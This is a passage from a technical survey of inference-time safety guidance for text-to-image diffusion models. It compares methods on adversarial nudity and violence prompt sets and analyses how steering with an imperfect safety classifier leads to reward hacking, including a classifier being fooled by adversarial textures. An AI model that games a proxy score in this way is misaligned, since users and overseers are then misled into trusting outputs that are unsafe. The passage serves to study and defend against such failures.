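On 95 Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method lowered the unsafe rate from 92% to 21%, compared with 24% for SLD and 64% for SAFREE. Its images also stayed closer to the originals, with an average similarity (one minus LPIPS) of 0.90, against 0.65 for SLD and 0.73 for SAFREE. A slower setting lowered the unsafe rate to 8%, but similarity fell to 0.84 and sampling took about three times as long as with the base model. Because the gradient passes through the diffusion network, memory use rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes, or to 23 at half precision. On 3,000 harmless captions, the CLIP score fell from 32.0 to 31.1.

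Na and colleagues also tested newer models on 250 prompts for violent pictures, with GPT-4o as the judge. At the strongest setting, the unsafe rate fell from 89% to 30% on FLUX, from 88% to 32% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 96% to 23% on Stable Diffusion XL. CLIP scores on harmless captions dropped by less than one point.

### Optimising on a predicted clean image

Sakurai and colleagues also change the text embedding, but they look for one change that works for a whole sampling run. Their method, T2S2,

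1. starts sampling and decodes the predicted clean picture at each of the first 10 of 28 steps,
2. stops as soon as the CLIP similarity between this picture and a forbidden concept exceeds 0.19,
3. adjusts the embedding by a few steps of gradient descent to reduce the similarity, and
4. restarts from the same starting noise with the new embedding.

The stronger of its two main settings allows five rounds of up to five gradient steps each. A sample that never crosses the threshold is identical to the base model's output, so the extra computation goes mainly to unsafe prompts. The median time for harmless captions stayed at 1.8 to 1.9 seconds at every budget, while on P4D it rose from 1.9 to 7.1 seconds.

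The procedure resembles the shooting method in optimal control, which simulates a path, scores its end, adjusts the control and simulates again. The shooting method would also penalise the size of the control. T2S2 solves a small optimisation problem at a single step. It scores one early prediction, treats the noisy state at that step as fixed when it computes the gradient, and limits the change only through weight decay, which pulls it mildly toward zero. Monitoring also ends after step 10, and Sakurai and colleagues report that it missed cases where unsafe content became detectable only later.

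The table shows their results with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The five middle columns give the percentage of pictures in which NudeNet detected exposure.

| Method | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiff | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 5.9 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 23.0 | 28.1 | | 26.29 |
| SLD, medium | 5.5 | 40.8 | 45.5 | 22.5 | 29.5 | 3.91 | 26.26 |
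| SLD, maximum | 2.8 | 24.4 | 21.5 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 37.86 | 26.00 |
| SAFREE | 2.8 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 11.9 | 17.6 | 31.81 | 26.13 |
| T2S2, strong setting | 2.6 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.03 | 26.00 |

T2S2 is only slightly better than SAFREE or the strongest form of SLD on I2P, but its advantage is larger on the optimised prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the P4D rate from 72.8% to 5.4%. AdvUnlearn, a fine-tuning method, lowered the rate to 1.3%, but its CLIP score on harmless captions was 23.6, compared with 25.3 for T2S2 and 25.9 for the base model.

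The FID column is hard to interpret. Sakurai and colleagues say they compare with real photographs, but a value of 3.91 is implausibly low for that. It would make sense as a distance from the base model's own pictures, since medium SLD changes them little. But in another table they report 13.0 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any safeguard, which would be zero if measured that way.

Safety guidance performs worse with longer lists of forbidden concepts. When the list grew from nudity alone to nudity, two cartoon characters and a painter, the P4D rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 23% to 34%, and the FID rose from 13.0 to 27.2.

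### Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control* (DSC) adds a correction to an existing safeguard, either SLD or SAFREE, at each sampling step. It compares the push away from unsafe content with the direction that follows the user's prompt. One option applies the push in full. A gentler option removes part of the push's component along the prompt direction, half of it when the cosine between the two is 0.28 and all of it at 0.56. If neither passes a set of checks, including a maximum cosine of 0.56, the sampler uses only the original safeguard. The correction fades over the last 28% of sampling.

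The paper calls this an "explicit state-dependent control process", and it is feedback, because the correction depends on the current state. But DSC has no cost function, value function or model of later steps, and the paper proves no theorems about it. Its rules and thresholds are heuristics described in control terms. Because of the fallback, DSC also adds nothing when unsafe and wanted content overlap most, which is the situation that motivated the method.

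The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the stochastic DDPM sampler and 50 steps. They also included Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), an earlier add-on that changes the sampling path. The table gives unsafe rates in percent.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score | Least KL on MMA-Diffusion (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 25.0 | 31.4 | 0 |
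| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 0.06 |
| SLD + SGF | 22.8 | 35.3 | 29.7 | 36.8 | 28.1 | 1.70 |
| SLD + DSC | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 32.7 | 28.7 | 2.27 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.3 | 31.0 | 0.66 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 5.1 | 16.4 | 42.3 | 23.7 | 30.4 | 1.22 |
| SAFREE + DSC | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 21.0 | 30.4 | 2.28 |

The last column, calculated here rather than measured in the paper, applies the earlier lower limit on KL divergence to the unsafe rates with and without the safeguard. The limit also holds for averages over prompts because it is a convex function of the two rates. Any method that cuts the unsafe rate from 96.2% to 16.7% must shift the outputs by an average KL divergence of at least 2.28 nats, a level at which Pinsker's inequality no longer limits side effects.

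DSC has the lowest unsafe rate in every comparison, but the Ring-A-Bell set has only 79 prompts, so the gap there between 5.1% and 2.5% is two pictures. MMA-Diffusion, with 1,000 prompts, gives stronger evidence. With SAFREE, DSC's unsafe rate on that set was 25.6 percentage points below SGF's (95% confidence interval 22.4 to 28.8). Adding DSC to SAFREE took 0.16 more seconds per picture. On Stable Diffusion 3, adding DSC lowered SAFREE's Ring-A-Bell rate from 27.8% to 3.8%.

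### How reliable the judges are

In the DSC experiments, five doctoral students checked the detectors by labelling all 1,000 MMA-Diffusion pictures from each method without knowing which method had made them.

| Judge | SLD + SGF | SLD + DSC | SAFREE + SGF | SAFREE + DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 43.1% | 12.8% | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2% | 12.1% | 48.7% | 6.9% |
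| Human | 44.1% | 15.3% | 47.9% | 13.1% |

DSC scores better than SGF with every judge, but the judges' errors depend on the method. NudeNet's estimate of the unsafe rate was about a third too low for SLD with SGF and slightly too high for both versions of DSC. For SAFREE with DSC, the two newer safety models found about half as many unsafe pictures as people did. On CoPro, a prompt set with seven categories of harm, adding DSC to SAFREE cut the unsafe rate by 42% according to the standard classifier and by 18% according to people.

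A classifier's errors are more worrying when it both steers the generator and judges the results. NudeNet does both in Na and colleagues' nudity tests, so a nude picture that it misclassifies as safe counts as a success. They repeated the evaluation with another classifier, and their method still did best at comparable similarity to the original pictures, although the classifiers disagreed somewhat. Jeon and colleagues used Q16 as both a training reward and a judge, and they also added a second classifier. T2S2 separates the roles better in its nudity tests, where CLIP steers and NudeNet judges. In its tests on removing cartoon characters, CLIP does both, with GPT-4o-mini as an additional, independent judge.

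The choice of models and prompts limits the evidence too. Much of it comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that *SafeDiffusion-R1* still used for its main nudity test in 2026. The optimised prompt lists are fixed and older than the newest safeguards, so a low rate of unsafe images on them doesn't show how well a safeguard would work against someone who adapts to it.

### A missing comparison with filtering

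None of the three recent guidance studies compares its method with generating new pictures until one passes the detector. On average, this would take at least 26 draws on MMA-Diffusion, where 3.8% of the base model's pictures pass NudeNet, and at least five on Ring-A-Bell.

In *SPOT*, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) test a method in which a language model rewrites risky prompts, the unmodified generator draws a picture, and a vision-language model checks it. If the picture fails, the process starts again. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6% of the pictures generated from I2P prompts were inappropriate, compared with 9% for SAFREE, 19% for SLD and 36% without a safeguard. The FID on harmless captions was 32.5, almost the same as the base model's 32.3, while SAFREE's was 37.9. The method left 97.7% of harmless prompts unchanged.

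The prompt-rewriting method needed 1.78 attempts per prompt on average, and 3.6% of prompts failed every allowed attempt. Rewriting matters a great deal because only 4.4% of pictures from unchanged prompts passed the check at a strict threshold. But it also changes what the user asked for, so the results don't follow the base distribution for the original prompt conditioned on safety.

### Drift from the base model

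None of these studies reports control cost or KL divergence alongside its safety results for images. Na and colleagues give KL values only for their two-dimensional example. The DSC paper reports the average length of its corrections, but computing the control cost would require measuring them in units of the sampler's noise and including the steering from SLD or SAFREE itself.

A measured control cost would give an upper bound on the output KL. *Stochastic Optimal Control Sampling for Diffusion Inverse Problems* (2026) also states this guarantee for image restoration. The DSC results could have included the control cost, because DSC's sampler adds noise. T2S2 and most of Na and colleagues' experiments use deterministic samplers, for which the path KL is infinite whenever guidance changes the path.

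Lee and colleagues come closest to studying drift. They prove, for instance, that lowering the unsafe rate on a prompt from 50% to 5% requires a total variation distance of at least 45 percentage points from the base model. They also plot the unsafe rates of many methods against the FID between each method's pictures and the base model's on harmless captions. Safer methods tend to have a higher FID, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that FID does not measure total variation directly. The movement required by the theorem is also on unsafe prompts, whereas the plot covers only harmless ones, where a perfectly selective method would not move at all. The trend is therefore better evidence that current methods are unselective than that safety must reduce quality on ordinary prompts.

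Ordinary FID doesn't measure drift from the base model, because it doesn't use the base model's pictures as its reference. On harmless captions, Na and colleagues' method scored 22.0 against the base model's 23.2, and SAFREE with DSC scored 21.0 against 25.0. Both scores are better than the base model's, although a sampler with no drift would only match it. LPIPS uses the base model's pictures as its reference, but it measures how much each picture changed, much like a transport penalty. A sampler could follow the exact tilted distribution and still turn a given starting noise into a completely different picture, so it could do badly on LPIPS while staying as close to the base model in KL divergence as its reward allows.

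## Steering with an imperfect safety score

Even a sampler that draws from the tilted distribution exactly is only as good as its reward. No program can compute how safe an output really is (the true reward $v$), so developers steer with a proxy reward $r$, such as a classifier's score. Inference-time reward hacking occurs when stronger steering keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

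The three pictures in the earlier example had rewards 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the classifier misjudges a few explicit pictures, giving them a proxy reward of 4 although their true reward is 0. These pictures make up 0.1% of the base model's outputs.

| | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=3$ | $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, recognised | 49.9% | 17.5% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Suggestive | 30.0% | 28.6% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
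| Harmless | 20.0% | 51.9% | 65.7% | 32.3% | 6.3% |
| Explicit, overrated | 0.1% | 1.9% | 17.9% | 65.1% | 93.5% |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.17 | 3.27 | 3.87 |
| Mean true reward | 0.70 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.36 | 1.52 | 4.30 | 6.32 |

The true reward peaks near $\beta=1.65$. By $\beta=3$, the steered model produces explicit pictures more often than the base model. The average scoring error rises from 0.004 in the base distribution to 2.6 at $\beta=3$, because steering selects outputs partly for their errors.

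As $\beta$ increases, the mean true reward changes at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}_{p^*}(v,r)$. This covariance is positive at first, since safer pictures mostly score higher. It turns negative once the pictures differ mainly in whether they are harmless or overrated by the score.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, express the total change using the base model alone:

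$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[v]-\mathbb{E}_p[v]=\mathrm{Cov}_p\!\left(v,\frac{e^{\beta r}}{Z}\right).$$

A developer who can label base samples could therefore predict the effect of steering before trying it. In their tests, estimates of the gain in proxy reward typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. That is too few here because even 1,000 samples would include no overrated picture 37% of the time, and the estimate would then show no decline.

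### What a KL budget guarantees

If the true reward is bounded, Pinsker's inequality limits how far a given KL divergence can lower its average. A bound on the scoring error gives a different guarantee, which holds for any $\beta$. The tilted distribution does at least as well as the base model on the steering objective, so $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r]-\mathrm{KL}\ge\beta\,\mathbb{E}_p[r]$. If $r$ and $v$ differ by at most $\eta$ on every output, then

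$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[v]\ge\mathbb{E}_p[v]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\beta}-2\eta.$$

Steering then cannot lower the average true reward by more than $2\eta$, but the condition must hold for every output, however rare. In the example, $\eta$ is 4, so the guarantee only limits the loss to 8, which is too loose to be useful.

A KL budget can fail completely when the safety score's errors are unbounded. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed rewards, whose probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that for such rewards, some distribution achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

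The construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability that the proxy reward exceeds it to about $1/t$. Suppose this probability is $t^{-3}$ under the base model, for $t\ge1$. With a threshold of 100, raising the probability from one in a million to 1% increases the average proxy reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the base model. With a threshold of 10,000, the same increase requires 0.002 nats. If the proxy reward were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, it would require 1.1 nats. With the threshold of 100, the other 99% of outputs follow the base distribution almost exactly, so the average of a true reward between 0 and 1 can change by at most about 0.01.

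This result shows that such distributions exist, but not that a particular sampler will find them. However, when the reward is heavy-tailed, $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\beta r}]$ is infinite for every positive $\beta$, so the control problem has no tilted distribution to target. Using the log probability of being safe as the reward avoids this problem because it cannot exceed zero. Log-odds have no upper bound, so they don't guarantee a finite expectation.

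Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed, the true reward of the optimal distribution grows without limit as $\beta$ increases. They assume that the true reward is also light-tailed but has no upper bound, and that the errors are independent of the true reward. They consider independence unlikely in practice, and it fails in the example because the errors occur only on explicit pictures.

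The reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave approximately normal-looking scores to 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that its errors are light-tailed.

### When the true reward has a single peak

Most experiments on reward hacking at inference time use best-of-$n$, which has nearly the same tradeoff between reward and KL as tilting. It needs no guidance term, so any loss comes from the score rather than poor steering.

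Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns as selection gets stronger: the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state as a theorem that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once, but this claim is too broad. Suppose an output is safe exactly when its proxy rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999. The chance that best-of-$n$ returns a safe output then rises from 40% at $n=1$ to 61% at $n=3$, falls to 5% at $n=45$ and rises again to 99% at $n=5{,}000$.

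Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, supply the missing condition. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of outputs at proxy rank $u$. The average true reward of best-of-$n$ is

$$\int_0^1Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du,$$

and as $n$ changes, this curve has no more turning points than $Q$ has. If $Q$ has a single peak, the curve has at most one peak. If $Q$ never falls, neither does the curve.

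They also work out the limit of the average true reward for large $n$ when the proxy is a bounded true reward plus an independent error. With Gaussian errors the average approaches the maximum true reward, with Laplace errors it levels off below the maximum, and with heavy-tailed errors such as Student's $t$ it returns to the base model's average. If the errors are not independent and vary most among outputs with low true reward, even Gaussian errors can push it below the base model's average.

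Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find a similar effect with two groups of outputs, correct and incorrect, whose scores are Gaussian. If the correct group has the higher mean but the smaller standard deviation, best-of-$n$ improves at first and then gets worse. The best incorrect score catches up at roughly $n^\star$ candidates, where

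$$\log n^\star=\frac12\Big(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\Big)^2.$$

With means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, $n^\star$ is about 23.

The same model gives an exact answer for tilting. If the groups are safe and unsafe outputs, tilting multiplies the odds of a safe output by

$$\exp\!\Big(\beta(\mu_c-\mu_w)-\tfrac{\beta^2}{2}(\sigma_w^2-\sigma_c^2)\Big).$$

With the same numbers, the odds peak at $\beta=1.04$ and return to their original value at $\beta=2.08$. Beyond that point, the steered model is less safe than the unsteered one.

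Gui and colleagues found that such failures were uncommon in public data covering 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, and that all the failures occurred in code generation. But the data contained only 32 responses per prompt, and Gui and colleagues also prove that errors confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of ranks have little effect until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. A test with 32 responses therefore can't rule out failure at $n=1{,}000$.

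### Filtering first and ranking afterwards

Many systems apply a safety filter and then choose the most helpful response that passes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how errors at the two stages combine. If 1.7% of the outputs for a prompt are safe, and the filter accepts all of those and 1% of the unsafe ones, 37% of the accepted outputs are unsafe. Ranking by helpfulness can raise the chance of selecting an unsafe response above 37% if the unsafe outputs that pass tend to get the highest helpfulness scores.

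One experiment generated 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard and ranked those that passed with the Beaver reward model. A separate classifier was used as the ground truth for safety. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The responses and the filter were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the ranking.

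One remedy is to penalise the $\chi^2$ divergence from the filtered base distribution, which grows much faster than KL when a few outputs gain a lot of weight. If a share $\kappa$ of the accepted outputs is unsafe, the share after ranking is at most

$$\kappa+\sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

At $\kappa=1\%$ and $\chi^2=1$, this is 11% for any number of candidates. The penalty cannot remove unsafe outputs that passed the filter. With Skywork, the cautious rule selected unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, more than plain ranking did.

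### Best-of-Poisson and hedging

Best-of-Poisson is the earlier variant of best-of-$n$ in which Khalaf and colleagues draw one plus a Poisson number of candidates. If the Poisson variable has mean $\mu$, the kept output's rank has density

$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

Best-of-Poisson has the same exponential factor as a distribution tilted by rank, which explains why the two are nearly indistinguishable in KL. It is therefore a practical substitute for tilting, with one adjustable parameter and no normalising constant to compute.

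The match is with tilting by rank rather than by raw score. This offers some protection against overrated outputs, because the top-ranked output gets the same weight however high its score is. In the picture example, tilting by rank with $\beta=10$ would give the overrated pictures a share of only 1%.

Hedging means choosing the selection strength at which the true reward peaks. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a calibration set with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to ranks and solves for the strength at which the derivative of the true reward is zero. For a tilt by rank, the derivative is zero when true reward and rank have zero covariance among the steered outputs. If $Q$ has several peaks, this can also happen at a lower peak or a trough.

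The first experiment used 60,000 summaries of one text and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward among the top-scoring summaries. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, hedging achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-$n$, starting at around 50 candidates.

A more realistic experiment trained small proxy models on preferences from a larger reward model, which served as the true reward. The proxies scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and hedging stopped at the peak. In others the proxy was misleading from the start, so it was best not to steer.

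### Smoothed best-of-n and its regret bounds

Smoothed best-of-$n$ draws $n$ candidates and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. It approaches the tilted distribution as $n$ grows, and ordinary best-of-$n$ as $\beta$ grows. Aminian and colleagues bound its regret, the gap in average true reward from the best possible distribution. With unlimited candidates, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\beta}\,\Big(\sqrt{C_r}+\sqrt{C_v}\Big)+\frac{\log C_v}{\beta},\qquad \varepsilon_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta(r-v)^2}\big].$$

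$C_r$ is one over the base probability of the outputs with the highest proxy reward, and $C_v$ is the same for the true reward. The last term comes from smoothing and shrinks as $\beta$ grows. The error measure $\varepsilon_\beta$ increases with $\beta$, from the mean squared error to the largest squared error. If 0.1% of outputs have an error of 1 and the rest have none, $\varepsilon_\beta$ is 0.003 at $\beta=2$ and 0.31 at $\beta=10$.

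A lower regret bound does not imply lower regret, so the moderate $\beta$ that the bound suggests for an imperfect proxy can do worse than best-of-$n$. Suppose the base model is safe half of the time, and a yes/no classifier errs only by accepting unsafe outputs that make up 0.1% of the total. The bound is about 0.45 for smoothing with $\beta=3$ and 2.8 for best-of-$n$, but the actual regret is 0.049 for smoothing and 0.002 for best-of-$n$. Smoothing does worse here because it still lets through many outputs that the classifier correctly rejects.

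In an experiment on safety prompts with a language model as judge, best-of-$n$ with a weak reward model got worse as the number of candidates grew. Smoothing reduced this decline.

### Best-of-Tails

The right amount of caution can differ between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, weight each candidate by

$$\big[1+(\alpha-1)\beta r\big]^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

which approaches the exponential weight $e^{\beta r}$ as $\alpha$ falls to 1 and equals the more cautious $1+\beta r$ at $\alpha=2$. For a candidate with $\beta r=10$, the weight relative to one with zero reward is about 22,000 at the first extreme, 36 at $\alpha=1.5$ and 11 at $\alpha=2$.

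The method chooses $\alpha$ for each prompt from the spacing of the highest proxy scores. It moves $\alpha$ toward 2 if many candidates score near the maximum, and toward 1 to exploit high scores when they are rare. Hsu and colleagues call the case with many high scores a heavy tail, but their scores are bounded, so this isn't the heavy-tailed error of *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

The experiments compared Best-of-Tails with exponential and linear weighting on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, using up to 1,024 candidates. Exponential weighting often led to reward hacking, and linear weighting stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached higher true rewards than linear weighting without the later decline seen with exponential weighting. The tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, and the rule that turns it into $\alpha$ is a heuristic. The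 method also uses only proxy scores, so it cannot check whether the top-ranked candidates have high true rewards.

### Why scores fail where steering sends samples

A classifier learns from finished, mostly ordinary images or texts, and its average accuracy measures its performance on those. Exact steering shifts probability toward rare outputs, which contribute little to that average, and favours those the classifier scores too high.

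Approximate guidance can also produce outputs that the base model almost never would. Nguyen and colleagues point out that reward models trained on clean samples often overestimate the rewards of such outputs. Following the score's gradient makes this worse because it favours any change that raises the score. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes an optimiser that raised an image's preference score by adding unnatural fine-grained noise patterns. The resulting images act as adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a network's errors. A safety classifier could likewise rate an unsafe picture as safe because of a texture that viewers hardly notice.

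Dandapanthula and Boffi found that biased guidance caused over-optimisation even with a correct reward, so degraded outputs alone do not prove that the score is wrong.

### What each remedy needs to know

| Remedy | What the developer must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower $\beta$ | Roughly how far to trust the score | Also gives up real gains in safety |
| Hedging | True rewards for a calibration set | Misses errors too rare to appear in the set |
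| Stopping early without labels | That scores form two Gaussian groups, with good outputs higher on average | Stops at the wrong point if the groups are wrong |
| Capping the score | The level above which scores stop being informative | Does nothing about errors below the cap |
| $\chi^2$ penalty | A range for the scores and a penalty weight | Keeps unsafe outputs that passed the filter |
| Best-of-Tails | Proxy scores for many candidates | Cannot recognise an undeserved high score |
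| Averaging several scorers | That their errors are independent | Keeps errors that the scorers share |

The rule for stopping without labels comes from Yano and colleagues, who fit two Gaussians to the proxy scores and assume that the Gaussian with the higher mean contains the correct answers. For safety, this assumption could fail if the proxy overrates a common type of output.

Capping the reward is simple and can be very effective. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that strong steering with an uncapped reward raised the generated text's score, but its win-or-tie rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4 fell below 40%. A tight enough cap on the reward per token prevented this. In the picture example, a cap of 2 would keep the overrated pictures below 0.5% at any $\beta$.

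Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when the errors of $n$ scorers are independent and average to zero, the loss from using their mean shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Scorers that start from the same pretrained model often share errors, which averaging does not remove. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calibrate how much weight each of several reward models gets instead of weighting them equally, and report less reward hacking.

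Any remedy that uses labels depends on which outputs the developer labels. In the example, a set of base samples can easily include none of the overrated pictures, but 20 samples steered at $\beta=2$ include at least one 98% of the time.
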